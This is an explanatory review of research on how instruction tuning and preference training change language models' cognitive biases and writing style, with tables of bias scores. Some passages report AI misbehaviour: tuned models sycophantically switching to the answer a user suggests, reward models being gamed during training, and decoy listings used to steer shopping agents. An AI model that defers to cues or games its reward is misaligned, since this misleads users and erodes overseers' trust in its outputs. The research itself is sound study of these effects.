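# How instruction tuning changes the cognitive biases and writing style of language models

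## How a base model is turned into an assistant

Instruction tuning turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers use it to make models useful, and it does this very well, but it also causes unintended changes. Researchers who compare models before and after tuning have found human-like errors of choice and reasoning, and a recognisable writing style, in the tuned models. What the training consists of and who supplies its material may help explain these changes.

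### What a base model does

Every chat assistant starts as a base model, which developers have pretrained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, that a base model does not answer you, "it continues you". If you type "What is the capital of France?", the model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions usually come in lists.

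Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a real example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". It then moved on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, responded to the same opening with two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

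In early trials for *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found that base models kept asking questions instead of choosing an option. To work around this, they compared the probabilities that each base model gave to the possible answers. With tuned models, they could usually read the choice from the reply.

Base training for recent models can also include the kind of material used in tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The team deliberately mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning into a late phase of base training. Comparing such a model before and after tuning may therefore miss the effects of that earlier material.

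This section uses the request "Explain in no more than 40 words why bread rises" to illustrate each stage of training. The answers below are invented. A base model might continue the request with "Explain in no more than 40 words why pastry flakes. Explain in no more than 40 words why cakes sink. Answers on page 112."

### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. It uses a collection of requests, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Developers put these into a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. As in pretraining, training then raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer. Developers often don't train the model to predict the request itself, as Lambert notes, so that it learns only to write the reply.

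After this stage, the example answer might read: "Yeast in the dough turns sugar into carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas, so the dough swells."

People wrote the training examples for early assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their supervised fine-tuning set held about 13,000 requests, some written by contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's customers. Contractors wrote the answers.

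Other models now write much of this material. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the general chat version, has about 2.15 million prompts. About 300,000 of these come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also had OpenAI models generate entire conversations, including the user's side, for some of the tool-use training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used nine million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets already contained answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models.

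The source of the example answers affects the model's style, because training raises the probability of their bullet points along with their facts. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compared human answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same instructions and found the model's more alike. On coding questions, a measure of vocabulary variety had a standard deviation of 24.2 across the human answers and 8.1 across the model's. On general questions the gap was smaller, 20.5 against 16.1. Among training sets of similar quality, the more uniform ones also produced better-performing models, which gives developers a reason to prefer uniform answers.

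Researchers disagree about how deeply SFT changes a model. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 curated examples and proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, while later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. Lambert rejects this as a general account, pointing to the gains in reasoning that later training now brings, and Chang and colleagues treat SFT as a stage that builds abilities. The disagreement is mostly about skill, since both sides accept that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal.

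### Learning from comparisons

An example answer shows the model one thing to write. Preference training instead uses judgments about which of two or more answers is better. These judgments apply to whole answers and also show the model what to avoid.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine of their models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair of answers, training raises the number for the one the contractors preferred and lowers it for the other.

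The last step was reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 more customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far training moved the model from its SFT version. The reward model's scores took the place of human ratings in this step. Any number used this way is called a reward signal, whatever produces it.

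The reward models used to train InstructGPT captured human preferences only roughly. They predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. During training, the contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. However, a separate set of raters preferred InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the contractors did.

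Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, to train the language model to give the chosen answer a higher likelihood (*WildTrace*, 2026).

In recent recipes, the "preference" data may not reflect any person's preferences. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 260,000 prompts with paired answers. For many of them, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two answers. For other pairs, a GPT model scored a set of answers, and the developers used the worst as the rejected one. They had first tried pairing answers from uniformly strong models, but the answers differed too little for the model to learn much from them.

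This design passes on any consistent difference between the two writers, wanted or not. For example, Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen answers were often much longer, so they dropped pairs from the chat data whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. Subtler differences in phrasing would presumably get through a length filter.

In the illustration, preference training might produce this answer: "Great question! Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas in thousands of tiny bubbles, which expand and give the loaf its light, airy texture. Want tips for a better rise?" A rater who likes warmth and detail could well prefer this to the SFT answer, even though it is two words over the limit.

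### Checkable tasks and written characters

Recent models also train on tasks that a program can grade. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. For Olmo 3, one program compares a mathematical answer with the known result, another runs code against tests, and a third checks whether a reply follows the constraints in the request. The model writes several attempts, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

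A program that counts words would reject the 42-word answer about bread because of its length. After this stage, the model might write an answer of the right length: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas in tiny bubbles, which expand in the oven and give the loaf its light, airy texture." The phrase "light, airy texture" remains because the program checks only the number of words.

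Compliments and padding don't improve a reply's score on a unit test, but a test can measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This stage can also involve judgments of taste. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning are general chat, where another language model scores the reply for quality, sometimes against a reference answer.

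Some developers also train for personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts with a written list of character traits. A teacher model receives the list and an instruction to embody the traits. Its answers become the chosen answers in DPO pairs, and the model being trained supplies the rejected ones. Training on these pairs moves the model towards the character without showing it the list. If the list called for dry humour, the answer about bread might become: "Yeast eats sugar and burps carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas, so the dough swells. Every loaf is, technically, a well-managed indigestion problem."

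The order of these stages varies. Olmo 3 Instruct goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, and its SFT starts from a model that has already had SFT on long reasoning. Rufus-Air has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of training on tool use, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last to limit the model's exposure to its reward, which is the easiest to game. According to Lambert, several developers now train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then use all of them to train a single final model.

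Scores taken between stages give a first idea of each stage's effect. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare chat answers with those of a reference model, adjusting for length. On this benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct won 42% of comparisons after SFT, 70% after DPO and 60% after reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air's win rate in creative writing rose from 39% to 53% with RLHF. Preference training evidently changes open-ended writing a lot, at least as judged by models, but win rates don't show which features of the writing changed.

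### What "instruction tuning" refers to

Papers use "instruction tuning" in two senses. Lambert uses it for SFT alone and calls the whole process "post-training". *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also treats preference training as a separate, later step, and Itzhak and colleagues treat instruction tuning and RLHF as separate methods. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues use the term for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including training on ratings.

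The claim that "instruction tuning causes X" may mean that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers causes X, or that the whole training sequence does, without identifying which stage is responsible. From here on, "instruction tuning" or "tuning" means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and a "tuned model" is the result. Findings from papers that use the term for SFT alone are labeled as such.

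### Cognitive biases and stylistic habits

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in choice or judgment caused by something that should not affect it. Itzhak and colleagues, following the psychology of choice, call such factors "supposedly irrelevant". For example, a buyer might prefer the cheaper of two phones, then switch to the more expensive one after seeing a third phone that is plainly worse than the expensive one, even though the first two have not changed. Researchers detect the bias by comparing choices made with and without the irrelevant factor, and neither choice has to be wrong.

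A stylistic habit is a word, construction or format that a model uses much more or much less often than some comparison, such as human writers or its own base model. The comparison has to be stated because a model can use semicolons more often than journalists do but less often than its base model does.

Cognitive biases and stylistic habits are different from social prejudice, which is what "bias" usually means in discussions of AI. Developers can train a model to avoid gender or racial stereotypes and still leave it open to the trick with the third phone. Biases and habits are also different from factual errors. A model with a strong stylistic habit may still be accurate, and a model may get a date wrong without being swayed by anything irrelevant. But a cognitive bias can cause an error in logic problems, when a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

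Comparing a base model with its tuned version is enough to show whether tuning changes the model's cognitive biases and stylistic habits. Early studies of this kind found that tuned models score higher on several biases and that their style is further from human writing. Finding out which part of tuning is responsible, whether the example answers, the comparisons between answers, the rewards or the choice of tasks, requires versions of the same model saved between stages or the training data itself. Most developers publish neither.

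## Biases in choice and logical reasoning

Itzhak and colleagues tested language models for the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias, which psychologists had long documented in people. For each bias, they wrote a control set of prompts and a closely matched treatment set containing the element that triggers the bias in people. They gave both sets to base models and to tuned versions of those models, and the tuned models mostly showed more bias. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from tuning and how much from the difficulty of testing base models.

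### Three tests taken from psychology

The decoy item adds prices and quality ratings to the earlier example of the three phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either is a sensible choice, depending on what the buyer cares about. The treatment version adds a third phone that is worse than Brand 2 but not worse than Brand 1, and people tend to move from Brand 1 to Brand 2. Brand 2 is the "target", the option that a biased chooser picks more often once the biasing element is present. The target is the more expensive product in some versions of the test and the cheaper one in others, and the two cases are scored separately.

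The certainty item is a choice between two lotteries. In the control version, Option A gives a 20% chance of $4,000 and Option B a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, Option A gives an 80% chance of $4,000 and Option B gives $3,000 for certain. People often choose A in the control version and B in the treatment version.

Option A has the higher average payout both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000). But taking B is not a mistake in itself, because a cautious person may accept a lower average for better odds. The mistake is to switch. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, lets a person attach any value u to each sum of money and then weighs that value by its probability. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the person should take A in the control version when

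0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives

0.80 × u($4,000) > 1.00 × u($3,000),

which is the condition for taking A in the treatment version. Whoever prefers A in one version must prefer it in the other, however much or little they like risk. (The paper's prose describes a slightly different change, in which only Option B becomes safer. A switch under that change could be ordinary caution, so the argument applies to items built like the printed one.)

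The belief item asks whether an argument is logically valid. The control version uses invented words and says that all zint are thade, some thade are snaff things, and therefore some zint are snaff things. The argument is invalid because the thade that are snaff things might not include any zint. The treatment version has the same form but says that all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, and therefore some diamonds are transparent. This argument is also invalid, but people tend to accept it because its conclusion is true.

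### Scores before and after tuning

The bias score is the difference between two proportions:

bias score = (share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the target) − (share of control prompts on which it picks the target)

A model that picks the target on 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's. For the lotteries, the target is the sure prize.

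For the syllogisms, the target is the correct answer, and valid and invalid arguments have separate scores. The paper defines both scores as comparisons between arguments about invented things and arguments about real things where judging by plausibility gives the right answer. A positive score therefore means that plausibility helped the model when it should have had no effect. The paper's later discussion of Flan-T5 only makes sense if the invalid score uses believable conclusions instead, so I would trust the sign of those scores more than their size.

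The decoy test covered frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, with 432 control prompts and 5,184 treatment prompts. The certainty test had 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts, and the syllogism test had 672 of each. Every decoy and certainty item appeared with its options in every possible order.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
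|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

DaVinci is the original GPT-3. The researchers treated davinci-002 as a version with supervised fine-tuning and davinci-003 as a version with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, although OpenAI did not publish the exact details. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning.

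On the certainty and belief tests, every tuned model scored higher than its base model. Ten of the twelve differences were statistically significant. The exceptions were the rise in the certainty score from T5 to Flan-T5 and the rise on valid arguments from DaVinci to davinci-002.

The decoy results are much less consistent. Only three of the eight scores for tuned models are positive. Flan-T5 showed the opposite of the expected effect with expensive targets because it already chose the more expensive product almost every time in the control version, which left the score no room to rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose the decoy, even though another product on the list was plainly better. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) report in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* that psychologists have criticised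 difference scores on related grounds, because changes that start from different baselines are hard to compare.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, for which no base version was available. It sometimes declined to choose, so they showed it one example first. GPT-4 was more biased than the older davinci-003 on decoys with expensive targets (0.38 against 0.00 in the same format), but less biased on certainty (0.20 against 0.43).

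### Whether the base models were free of bias

A base model can score near zero without making consistent choices. The researchers found that DaVinci nearly always picked the last option in the decoy test, whatever it was. If the products appear in every possible order, a model that always picks the last one will pick the target half the time when there are two products and a third of the time when there are three. Its score is then 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. DaVinci's two decoy scores were −0.15 and −0.17.

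The lotteries have two options in both versions, so the same habit would give a certainty score of exactly zero, which is what DaVinci got. The paper reports the habit only for the decoy test. If it carried over to the lotteries, the most striking contrast in the table, 0.00 against 0.67, would be between a model whose choices didn't depend on what the lotteries offered and one whose choices did.

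The syllogisms raise a similar problem. A model that calls every argument valid, or answers at random, will also have a bias score of about zero, because its answers don't depend on the content. Accuracy and bias rose together across DaVinci, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Itzhak and colleagues took this as evidence that better accuracy does not remove bias, but it fits equally well with the idea that a model has to engage with an argument before the argument's plausibility can affect its answer. GPT-4 was an exception, with 84% accuracy and lower belief scores than either tuned davinci model.

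The researchers also scored the models differently, using answer probabilities for base models and written replies for tuned ones. Research on grammar suggests that this can change results a lot. An earlier study had asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and concluded that they could not tell and leaned towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence from that study with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two a model found more probable. The models scored perfectly or nearly so on all but one construction, which people also find hard. When asked directly, davinci-002 and davinci-003 still scored close to chance. The lean towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci-002 once the question had the same wording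 and the same two answer options that people had seen.

The parallel is inexact. Hu and colleagues measured the probability of whole sentences, whereas Itzhak and colleagues measured the probability of answers to a question, which is closer to asking the model directly. Still, the same model can look competent by one method and incompetent by another, and here the method changed along with the training.

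Itzhak and colleagues addressed such worries in two ways. They corrected the base models' probabilities for any general preference for a phrase such as "Option 2", using a method called DC-PMI that compares each answer's probability after the full question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". They also found in small trials that scoring the tuned models this way gave similar results to reading their replies. This suggests that the scoring method made little difference for the tuned models, but it doesn't show how the base models would have scored if they had answered freely.

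Most base models' scores stayed low when the prompt began with a few examples of the format, which used harmless choices such as a white shirt or a black one. However, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's score without examples, so the base model was clearly capable of the bias. Mistral-Instruct's score also rose with examples, so a gap may remain when both models are given them.

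The evidence that tuning creates the certainty effect is weaker than the table suggests, because the rise was not significant in T5, the base Mistral model could show the effect when prompted differently, and DaVinci may have been choosing options by their position. The belief results are stronger, since all three base models scored near zero and format examples did not change that. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) later swapped tuning data between base models and traced biases mainly to pretraining.

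A more recent comparison, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the difference in scoring. It gave base and tuned versions of five models identical multiple-choice prompts and took the answer letter with the highest probability. Each question came in a plain version and a version with a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, a set of worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had already chosen a wrong answer. A model "flipped" if it answered the plain version correctly but chose the option the cue favoured when the cue was present.

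Base Llama 3.1 flipped on 11 questions and its tuned version on about 5,950. The gap was nearly as large for Gemma 2 (62 against 5,220) and Mistral (95 against 5,630). These counts may exaggerate the difference, because a model can only flip on questions it first gets right, and base models may get fewer right. The rates for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, account for this. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the model after supervised fine-tuning flipped on 57.7%.

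Qwen2.5 was the only model whose base version flipped more often than its tuned version. This might be because Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

They also tested whether base models detect the cues without acting on them. They took prompts on which a tuned model had either changed its answer or kept it, ran them through its base model, and tried to distinguish the two groups using the base model's internal activity. This worked little better with the cues than with the plain questions alone, except when a user directly suggested an answer.

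These cues differ from decoys and lotteries, and a user's opinion might reasonably count as weak evidence. The experiment also required models to answer immediately with one letter, so it did not test models that reason first. Still, it is better evidence than the 2023 comparison that tuning can make a model more responsive to parts of the prompt that should not affect its answer.

### Tests of newer models

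Most later studies have tested tuned assistants without also testing their base models, so they can't isolate the effect of tuning. They do show whether the biases have persisted across several generations of tuned models.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study, covered 30 biases and 20 models, with 30,000 tests set in 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager has to decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, a number that should not affect the decision. Every bias appeared in at least some models, usually in the same direction as in humans. The average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.41 for framing (a change of answer when the same facts are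 put differently), 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Two biases were strongly reversed, including status-quo bias, where the models preferred change.

A low score could be misleading here too. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had one of the lowest average levels of bias, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. A program that answered at random averaged about zero because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. When the researchers ignored the signs, it averaged 0.54, higher than any of the language models.

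*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. It tested seven models from four families on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, covering six biases. More thinking did not reliably reduce the size of any model's bias. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering slightly lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, but with so few items the result fell just short of significance.

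Kraishan also found that only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, and loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project) leaned opposite to the human direction in all seven models. Kraishan suggests as one possibility that heavy preference training has pushed models past neutrality. But the reversals may instead come from how the bias score was calculated. The benchmark's usual score subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by a sign, k, that comes with each item. Kraishan's formula reverses the subtraction and also multiplies by k. If the signs were carried over unchanged, a human-like shift would be scored as a reversal. This needs to be checked against the released code before anyone concludes that newer models have inverted human biases. The finding about reasoning is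 unaffected because it concerns the size of the shifts, not their direction.

Reasoning models fared better in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between risky options. The choices of the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost exactly matched those of an agent that always takes the higher average payout, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Their choices depended heavily on the order of the options and on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and they were more sensitive to that wording than people were.

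The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when there is something to calculate. Ge and colleagues' gambles included payoffs and probabilities, while a manager deciding on a budget has nothing to calculate. Even with gambles, reasoning helped the smaller open models less when they saw a list of past results instead of stated odds.

Ge and colleagues also found that Olmo 3 7B Think followed average payouts closely, while Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which shares its base model, did not. They saw no systematic effect from the preference training or reinforcement learning stages, and suggested that the two models diverge during supervised fine-tuning. If so, what the example answers teach a model matters more than whether it has been tuned.

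A preference for sure payouts can come from consistent caution as well as from a certainty effect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models accepted a gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials when the sure option equaled the gamble's average payout. Distinguishing the two explanations for this result requires a pair of questions like the lotteries above.

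The best models now make almost no errors on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 arguments and measured the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agreed and those where they conflicted. The gap was under two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, but 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

That last figure probably has little to do with belief. The researchers classified the conclusions of arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so about three quarters of all conclusions counted as unbelievable. Based on their published counts, a model that rejected every argument would get 78% right where logic and plausibility agreed and 26% right where they conflicted, for a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B, which accepted 93% of them, had a negative score.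 This problem doesn't affect the near-zero gaps of the strongest models, because those models got almost everything right.

Good results on famous problems may not carry over to new ones. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. In one problem, Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev got the classic version right all 500 times and an adapted version wrong all 500 times. Across 30 problems of this kind, it broke the rule in 54% of responses.

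Jev also shows a much larger framing effect when researchers score its probabilities rather than its answers. In the original human experiment on framing, the share of people choosing the safe option fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from gains to losses. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points on average. Scoring only answers could miss a similar shift in any model that prefers one option strongly enough.

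Biases also turn up when models act as agents, and they vary widely between developers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports confirmation-bias effects of 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 for GLM-5, with none detected for Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

### Whether a less biased model decides better

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions the assumption in most of these studies that bias is a fault to remove, pointing out that people's biases often serve them well. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. But a doctor may have considered the other treatments available and chosen the survival wording to give the patient hope. Whether a bias is an error or a useful adaptation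 therefore depends on the situation.

They also argue that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could swerve and hit one instead. A bias towards inaction keeps it on course. To correct the bias, someone has to decide that the car should swerve, and people disagree about whether it should. A developer who corrects a model used around the world is choosing one group's answer for everyone.

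This is a good objection to removing every bias wholesale, but it applies unevenly to the three tests. It has least force for the syllogisms. The question there is only whether a conclusion follows, and a model that answers from plausibility has answered a different question. (Plausibility is a sensible guide when someone wants to know whether a claim is true.)

The lotteries are a harder case because a cautious person can choose the $3,000 option both times and still be consistent. But a developer who trains a model to stop switching has to push it towards one option or the other. Training it to take the higher average payout makes it indifferent to risk, which is roughly how Ge and colleagues' reasoning models behave. Advice that ignores risk suits a company making thousands of small bets, but it could be bad for a family that badly needs the $3,000.

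The decoy effect is the hardest bias to justify in a model that shops for someone. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which decoys shifted the purchases of agents that operate ordinary graphical interfaces. A seller who knows this can list a third phone that nobody is meant to buy, to get the agent to choose the $350 one for the customer.

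## How much comes from pretraining, tuning data and chance

Two papers from 2025 reach different conclusions about where the biases of tuned models come from, but they can both be right because they address different questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped tuning data between base models and concluded that pretraining is the main source. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared a base model with its chat version and concluded that two biases in moral advice probably come from chat tuning. The first study explains why tuned models differ from one another, and the second examines what tuning does to a single model. If tuning pushed every model the same way, only the second kind of study would detect it.

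### Swapping the tuning data

Two finished assistants usually differ in both their base model and their tuning data, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Cross-tuning separates the two by training each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used OLMo-7B, an early relative of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, the base of Flan-T5. The first dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant, and OLMo's developers had used it to tune OLMo. The second, Flan, was the source of Flan-T5's training data and turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions with answers. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times, using only supervised fine-tuning, to produce twelve models.

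They chose these models because the data were public and because the original tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some tests. On valid syllogisms, tuning had changed OLMo's belief score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Swapping the instruction data should swap these leanings if the data caused them, but make little difference if the base models did.

Fully training models of this size is expensive, so the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also reduced the expense by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, to match the size of Tulu-2. To check that this reduced training was enough, they required the retrained models to recover at least 85% of the improvement that full tuning had brought on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

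### Differences that come from chance

The three runs of each combination used the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. Neither is related to cognitive bias, so the differences between runs show how much a score can change by chance.

Some bias scores varied widely between runs. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias in its three runs. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group. Someone who had trained only one of these T5 models could have reported a strong bias or none, depending on the run. Averaged over all 32 biases, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.10 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 on Flan. About two thirds of the average scores for OLMo on Tulu-2 were smaller than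 0.10. But overall MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and at 0.51 for T5 on Flan.

Each released model comes from a single training run, and a second run on the same data might have given a noticeably different score on a particular bias. This makes any comparison between one base model and one tuned model less certain, including most of those in the previous section.

Averaging scores over seeds brings them closer to those of the original, fully tuned models. The averages correlated with the original scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers call these correlations strong, but the averages account for only about a quarter of the variation in the original scores for OLMo and about a third for T5.

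Chance can't explain all of the mismatch, because T5's three runs on Flan scored close together on valid arguments (0.09, 0.11 and 0.11), far from Flan-T5's 0.50. The retrained T5 recovered almost nine tenths of the gain in general knowledge but only about a quarter of the shift in this bias. LoRA or the smaller data set is the likelier cause, so the experiment may understate how far full tuning moves a model's biases.

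### What similar models have in common

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky compared models across all 32 tests at once by writing each model's scores as a list, which they call a bias vector. The distance between two lists measures how much the two models differ overall. They divided the models into two groups twice, once by base model and once by instruction data, and measured which division produced the tighter groups.

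Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own group, and b its average distance from the members of the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

averaged over all the models. A score near 1 means two compact groups that lie far apart. A score near 0 means that the division says almost nothing about which models are alike, and a negative score means that models tend to be closer to the other group than to their own.

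Dividing the models by base model gave 0.104 and dividing them by instruction data gave 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Only the division by base model beat at least 95% of shuffled groupings. When the researchers used a finer measure, with 200 separate scenario scores for most biases, both divisions passed this test (0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data), so the instruction data did have a detectable effect. A standard clustering algorithm, given no information about the models' origins, also split them by base model, with two exceptions.

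These silhouette scores are low. Two models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than two with different bases, and two with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than two with different data. The base model matters more, but much of the difference between any two models seems unrelated to either the base or the instruction data.

Individual biases show how mixed the pattern is. These are averages over the three runs, from the paper's full results:

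| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The first two follow the base model almost exactly, and swapping the data changed them by only 0.02 to 0.05. Loss aversion follows the data instead, with all six runs on Tulu-2 scoring higher than all six on Flan. However, the original OLMo, which had full tuning on Tulu-2, scored −0.02, so this effect may be peculiar to the LoRA runs. It could also be a coincidence, since there were 32 biases to look through. The status-quo row mostly reflects differences between seeds.

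The researchers repeated the grouping test on six models released by other groups. These were versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by tuning data. This is useful support because these models had full tuning instead of LoRA, but it is statistically weak. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so any one grouping has a one-in-ten chance of scoring best by luck. The paper marks none of these scores as significant.

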